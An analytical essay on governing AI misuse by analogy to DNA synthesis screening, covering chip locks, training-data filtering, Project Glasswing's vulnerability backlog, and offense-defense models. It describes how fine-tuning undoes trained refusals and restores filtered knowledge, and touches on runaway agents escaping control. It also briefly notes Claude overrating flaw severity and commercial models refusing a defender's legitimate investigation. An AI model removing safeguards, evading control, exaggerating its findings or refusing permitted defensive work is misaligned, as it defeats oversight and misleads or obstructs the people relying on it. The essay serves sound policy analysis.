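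Cloud companies can still identify a very large training run by the amount of computing it uses. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 3,200 powerful chips for a year, and few customers rent on that scale. The chips also have to exchange data constantly, which makes it hard to divide the work among several companies. But running Mistral Large 4 takes only four chips, and someone who wants a hundred copies can rent the chips from different companies, because each copy works independently.

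Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the scams Puri simulated would mean watching nearly every business that uses AI. Identity checks would still discourage some criminals and help police trace others after an attack, but the cloud company couldn't use them to determine which customers were dangerous.

Screening is more promising at companies that host open models and charge for each answer, because they handle the requests themselves and could filter them as Anthropic does. A law requiring this would give them some of the duties of a DNA supplier and make casual misuse less convenient, but it wouldn't affect people who run the models on their own chips.

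### Locks on chips and locks on synthesizers

In principle, chip makers could give AI chips a lock like the one NSTM-6 requires in new benchtop synthesizers. A chip would stop working unless its manufacturer or a government authorized it.

The easiest control to build is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

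200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly can't be in mainland China. Tom Cotton, the senator who introduced the DNA screening bill, also introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require exported advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location. This could catch smugglers, but a chip in a permitted country can run a harmful model as well as a harmless one.

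A lock on a DNA synthesizer can do much more than a lock on an AI chip because the synthesizer needs the full sequence to make the DNA. A screener can compare that sequence with known threats before synthesis starts. An AI chip receives numbers to multiply, and the multiplications look much the same whether the model is translating a novel or attacking a bank. Telling the two apart would require inspecting the model and its instructions, so the lock would have to monitor everything the owner did with the chip.

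The fourth condition fails too. Making DNA on a benchtop machine usually takes hours, so the owner will hardly notice a short wait for approval. An AI chip performs many trillions of operations a second and can't wait for approval before each job. A licence could instead allow it to run for a month or perform a set number of operations. That would limit how much work the chip does, which is useful against a large training run or a large number of agents, but not what kind of work it does.

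Locks on synthesizers and chips apply only to new hardware. This is a far worse problem for chips, because people already own so many chips that can run small models, including those in ordinary laptops. Chip controls could be valuable for enforcing a treaty on large training runs, but they would be less effective than synthesizer locks for screening users.

### Safeguards inside an open model

The developer of an open-weight model receives no user requests to screen after the release, so any safeguard has to come with the weights. Trained refusals are often easy to undo because they change how the model responds without erasing most of the information stored in its weights.

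A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that could help someone misuse biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering didn't harm their other abilities.

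That is the best evidence that an open model's safeguards can last, but it has limits. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a day and a half on one powerful chip. A determined group could train for much longer. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the question, so a model with a search engine might find what its developers had removed. The models were also far smaller than today's leading open ones.

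Filtering worked less well for Evo 2, the model trained on genomes. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained it further on the genomes of viruses that infect humans, and it regained some of the ability that filtering had removed. The missing genomes are public and short, which probably makes them easier to restore than a wide body of practical knowledge.

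It is hard to see how filtering training data could work for hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of software as fixing one, so a developer who removed everything useful to attackers would be left with a model that was bad at programming. Filtering seems most worthwhile for narrow subjects that few users need, including some of the most worrying parts of virology.

### How long a refusal lasts

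The best reason to think screening can work for AI is that the provider of a hosted model has powers no DNA supplier has. It can record every request and answer, investigate suspicious accounts, and stop a conversation halfway through. It can also change its rules for everyone almost at once. Anthropic rewrote its biology filter in a matter of weeks, while the White House issued NSTM-6 fifteen months after the deadline President Trump had set. If a DNA supplier discovers that it shipped something dangerous, the customer already has the DNA. An AI provider can't take back an old answer either, but it can refuse the customer's next request, and a complicated attack usually takes many requests.

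The best reason to doubt that screening can work for AI is that providers can monitor users, refuse requests and close accounts only on their own services. Open models have recently lagged the best closed ones by about four to eight months. Once an open model can do the same job, a refusal from Anthropic or OpenAI does little more than make a capable attacker switch models. Strict monitoring may even encourage the switch. Puri argues that when OpenAI closes accounts it has caught helping with cyberattacks, models that run offline become more attractive to criminals. Distillation adds to the problem because a copied model lacks the original's filters, which is partly why Anthropic has made Fable 5.1 harder to distil.

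The second argument is stronger over any period longer than a year, but it doesn't make filters pointless. Suppose a new hacking ability appears in January and open models match it in July. A good filter denies the ability to most attackers for those six months, when software companies most need time to repair their products. By the following January, the same filter mainly stops people who are careless or don't know how to run an open model. There may be many such people, but the filter also still refuses honest defenders, who now face attackers with equivalent tools. Providers should therefore relax their filters on a hacking ability once open models have it, and concentrate on newer abilities. Anthropic may have reasoned similarly when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, although it says it made the change to help defenders.

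A filter that stops only careless people can be worth keeping in biology, because the harm could be far greater and few defenders need the dangerous knowledge.

### The order that still has to be placed

A person planning a biological attack can divide their questions among several AI models so that each question looks harmless, or ask an open model that nobody monitors. If they then need synthetic DNA, they still have to order it or make it on a machine. A supplier that receives an order can compare the sequence with known threats without knowing which model the person used or what they asked. The spread of open models therefore makes DNA screening more important, even though it makes AI screening less effective.

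That later check also has gaps, and AI-designed sequences are only one of them. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall worries a policy focused on synthetic DNA leaves open other ways of making a dangerous pathogen, since people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. But each of these routes still requires laboratory work.

A purely digital attack has no step equivalent to ordering DNA, because nobody has to manufacture or ship it. When someone uses an open model on a private computer to produce working malicious software, the next people who could stop it are those who run the target. Some crimes do meet a later obstacle, such as a bank that has to move the stolen money.

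## Can society defend against widely available AI as it does against disease?

A software patch is far easier to copy than a vaccine, which gives people defending computers one advantage over people fighting a disease. But in 2026 AI found flaws in software much faster than people repaired them. Defence has good long-term prospects against hacking and poorer ones against engineered pandemics, and it may not work at all against AI systems that escape human control.

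### Where defenders can step in

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new AI ability to the damage it causes into five steps. A developer creates the ability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm is that the criminal gets into the company's files. The wider effect might be that a hostile state buys the designs and copies a weapon.

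Access control works on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues are more interested in what they call adaptation, which means reducing the damage while taking it as given which abilities exist and who has them. They divide it into three stages:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or riskier. The company could keep its employees' contact details off the internet.
- Defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm. The company could train staff to recognise fake emails and let very few of them open sensitive files.
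- Remedy limits what happens afterwards. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen.

The paper uses "defence" more narrowly than usual. The word normally covers all three stages, so the table uses "blocking" for the paper's narrower sense. The cyberattack column mostly follows the paper's suggestions. The paper doesn't discuss pandemics, but its scheme extends to them easily.

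| Stage | Engineered pandemic | AI-driven attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | DNA screening, criminal penalties | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Blocking | Clean indoor air, masks, vaccines prepared in advance | Patches, AI tools that find flaws, shared warnings |
| Remedy | Treatment, quarantine, new vaccines | Backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, compensation |

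Defenders may have less time to develop a remedy after an AI-enabled attack than after a disease outbreak begins. A pandemic starts with a few infections and grows. If cases double every week, 100 infections become about 100,000 in ten weeks, so a quick remedy can prevent nearly all of the harm. A successful attack on a power grid may do much of its damage within hours or days, which leaves little time to design a new remedy.

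Bernardi and colleagues offer their lists as prompts for ideas and don't claim that any particular measure would work. They also warn that knowing what to do isn't enough. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### Bodies, computers and everything else

Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that society has far more to defend against AI than against disease. Pathogens attack human bodies, which change very little, are intensively studied and have evolved defences. An attacker with AI could also target computers, courts, political systems, infrastructure and the economy, few of which Manheim considers robust.

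One commenter objected that pathogens can also target agriculture and ecosystems. Manheim replied that other hosts, like humans, are stable, well adapted and increasingly well understood. This reply is only partly convincing, because farmers often plant a single variety of a crop over a huge area, where a disease that can kill one plant can kill nearly all of them.

Another commenter doubted that anyone would call immunology well understood, saying that an immunologist asked whether a new vaccine ingredient would make the body attack itself would recommend laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim answered that medicine at least has accepted methods for settling such questions, even if they are expensive. He thought there was no way to establish that an AI system was safe without deploying it.

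Manheim seems right about the number of targets, but a fixed target isn't always easier to defend, because defenders can't change it either. A programmer can rewrite a faulty program in an afternoon, which nobody can do with an immune system.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) distinguishes digital systems, which are generally the easiest to repair on a large scale, from physical and social systems, which often cost much more to change. For example, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The locks couldn't be updated remotely, so their owners would have had to replace them one at a time.

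Social habits can be even harder to change. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The trick works because people recognise one another by voice, and they would lose something valuable if they stopped. Manheim's long list of targets is worrying partly because many of them are social.

### Vaccines and patches

A company with a working vaccine still has to manufacture the doses, health workers have to deliver them, and people have to agree to take them. Some viruses still have no vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV as an example.

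Vaccination does have one great strength, which is that it can protect people who refuse it. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/R

If each infected person would infect three others in a population without immunity (R = 3), vaccinating two-thirds of people protects the rest by preventing sustained spread, assuming that the vaccine fully prevents infection and people mix at random. Software patches protect unpatched machines in this way only against programs that spread from machine to machine. If 95 of 100 hospitals install a patch, a human attacker can look for the other five.

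A software patch is much easier to distribute than a vaccine, but users stay exposed until they install it. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a programme in which IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, shared code that many business programs rely on. Many companies run old versions of the libraries, so the programme's engineers rewrite each fix for the version a customer uses. Companies outside the programme must wait for a public release. IBM and Red Hat haven't named the libraries or said how serious the flaws were, so it's hard to know how much safer the fixes make anyone.

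A patch can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox demonstrated. People who are slow to install a published patch may therefore be in more danger for a while than they were before its release.

### What early access achieved in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. In June Anthropic offered access to about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

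In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. By October, the reported total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and the article doesn't give the number fixed.

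Firefox shows how well early access can work. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the browser over two weeks. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a single release.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, had a harder time. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself. Before it reports a flaw, people usually have to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. Anthropic had by then reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

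Anthropic also publishes running totals for flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
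| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic may be missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched once the fix has been added to the project, and many users may not have installed it.

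In May Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out those still waiting for a patch and makes patching look faster than it is.

Critics have published much lower figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, took the number of fixes from Anthropic's public ledger. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, so 0.6% is a poor measure of how well maintainers responded. The ledger also seems incomplete. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes there in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

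The mismatch supports a different complaint, that outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected to the lack of detail and found something "fishy" about the data. Claude also appears to exaggerate. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. Part of the backlog is therefore less dangerous than it looks, but volunteers have to read every report to find out which part.

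Money and ownership explain much of the difference between Mozilla and the volunteers. Businesses using Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code, according to Anthropic. If open models lag by four to eight months, they should match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. Large companies used that lead time well, but many open-source projects probably needed paid engineers more than a better way to find flaws.

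### When more effort helps the defender

AI lets both attackers and defenders search for flaws much more thoroughly. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model to work out whom this favours. Suppose a program has N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The chance that the defender has also found any particular flaw is D/N, and a flaw that both have found is useless to the attacker. The expected number the attacker can use is

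S = A × (1 − D/N)

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of a system's 100 flaws, the attacker will on average have 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender still misses many flaws, but eventually helps the defender, who has few left to close. A border wall follows the same pattern, because attackers can easily walk around it when it is only half built.

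The model assumes that the defender fixes everything it finds. Glasswing shows why that matters. If the defender fixes only a fraction f of its discoveries before an attack, the formula becomes

S = A × (1 − f × D/N)

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes half | If it fixes 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
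| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

If the defender fixes less than half of what it finds, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. The 12% is the November figure for open-source projects, and it should rise as maintainers catch up. Still, the calculation suggests that the next dollar for defence should go to repairs.

Some of the model's other simplifications make defence look easier than it is, and others make it look harder. The model ignores the new flaws that programmers keep adding. It also ignores that attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find the same flaws, an overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe show favours the defender.

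They also explain when the advantage should eventually shift to the defender. The defender must be able to stop an attack at any point it fully covers, and to cover every point if it invests enough. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor stops its missile 70% of the time, on average 3 missiles get through when each side fires 10, and 30 get through when each side fires 100.

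Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that developing vaccines one disease at a time is more like missile defence than software repair. Nobody could prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen, and some, such as HIV, are hard to vaccinate against at all. Clean indoor air and good masks work against many airborne pathogens, including new ones, so they offer a better chance of full coverage, though people have to make, install and use them.

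### When openness helps the defender

Shevlane and Dafoe ask the related question of whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication gives attackers little if they would have made the discovery anyway or can't use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defenders benefit if a good countermeasure is possible, somebody will develop it, and it is easy to spread.

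Software flaws do well on these tests. Someone else will often find the same flaw, a patch removes it completely, and many programs update themselves. A method for making a virus does badly, because knowing it may do little to help anyone produce a vaccine. Nuclear research does worse, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, as the fake telephone call did. Software that detects AI voices might help, but phone companies would have to monitor ordinary calls to use it, and attackers could train their models to evade detection.

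AI has since become very good at finding software flaws, so part of AI governance now looks more like software security, where openness helps. But Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about software assumes that programmers can often write patches within weeks, which is less realistic when thousands of reports arrive at once. The case for publishing a general-purpose model is stronger if its developer has filtered out the dangerous virology, which mostly helps attackers.

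### Resilience or restriction?

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest mainly in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restrictions on AI depend on a single barrier, and that one discovery that made training cheaper could break it. Resilience spreads protection across many organisations and works wherever the attack comes from.

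Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the early internet. Self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage, and society responded with better browsers, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Anyone has long been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites.

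The precedent is encouraging about finding flaws, but AI agents can also carry out attacks. Mythos Preview could take an attack through a whole simulated network, which the older tools couldn't. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect an easy transition this time either. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses.

Barnett and Scher, writing for MIRI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), are much more pessimistic. They point out that defence would have to work against every kind of weapon capable of mass destruction, which they consider very demanding because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Threatening retaliation won't deter a suicide terrorist. They would prefer governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide.

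Some invented numbers illustrate the strength of their argument. If there were five such threats, and society had an independent 90% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of being ready for all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. A gap in those defences would lead to catastrophe only if someone exploited it. A worldwide halt has a similar weakness because it has to work everywhere. If ten countries each had an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten did would be 60%.

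Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case on hacking, where defenders can repair a flaw permanently and copy the repair. On pandemics, Barnett and Scher are more convincing, at least until countries have far more protection that works against any pathogen. In practice the two approaches often depend on each other. Glasswing could give defenders a head start only because Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could buy defenders time, and Barnett and Scher accept that better defences may avoid some risks. They disagree about what happens when the delay ends, and there is little evidence yet that defence against pandemics would be good enough.

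### Can newer models protect against older ones?

Some people reply to the pessimists that defenders can always use a better model than attackers have. Toner gives examples such as using GPT-6 to block attacks devised with GPT-5, or Claude 5 to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one use of the adaptation buffer.

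Defense against widely available AI is most plausible for software that rarely changes. Once programmers fix a flaw and users install the patch, no older model can exploit it. Defenders can then use each new model to find and fix more flaws before attackers get a model that could find them.

But a better model protects only people who can use it. In July, Hugging Face's staff had to use an open model to investigate an attack because commercial models refused to help. Anthropic has since widened access. CNA reports that Anthropic's October 2026 programme lets open-source maintainers and security teams apply to use its strongest models with fewer safeguards, and that the fewest restrictions are reserved for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls.

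Defenders also have to make the repairs before attackers get their own model, which often didn't happen with Glasswing. In biology, even a perfect vaccine designed on the first day would still need trials and manufacturing. And defenders have to stay ahead in every generation of models. If a criminal group or a hostile state got the best model first, it would have the advantage instead.

### AI that nobody controls

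Ordinary security would help against a runaway agent of roughly today's ability, because a patched program is as hard to break into for an agent like those in the July incident as it is for a criminal. Defending against an AI system more capable than the people trying to stop it is more difficult.

Toner explicitly excludes the danger of machines smarter than people from her argument. People have long experience of technologies that put powerful tools in the wrong hands, and have usually adapted over time, but they have no experience of such machines, and she is much less confident that adaptation will help there. Disease isn't a reassuring guide either. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but an advanced AI system might also read the plans for the next defense and act before people had a chance to learn from their first mistake.

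Bernardi and colleagues also apply their scheme to a slower loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make better ones. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work to avoid this, and using human approval, audits and whistleblower protection to block it. As a remedy, they suggest that agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities act against companies that damage consumers' interests.

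These measures make sense while people can still judge what the systems are doing. Bernardi and colleagues themselves foresee that AI's work may become too hard for people to supervise alone, leaving them reliant on AI auditors. A worse problem is that the proposed remedy, removing an AI system, works only if officials still have the power to remove it. People also cannot count on the newest model to protect them when that model is the one they are worried about.

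Restrictions against this danger have to be in place before the system exists or gains much power. Toner's objection to permanent restrictions concerns fixed capabilities, so it doesn't apply here. Besides export controls on chips, she sees some promise in controls built into the chips, which might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Barnett and Scher want to be able to stop frontier AI development altogether. The closest precedent in biology is the American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which is meant to keep scientists from creating a pathogen that nobody could defend against.
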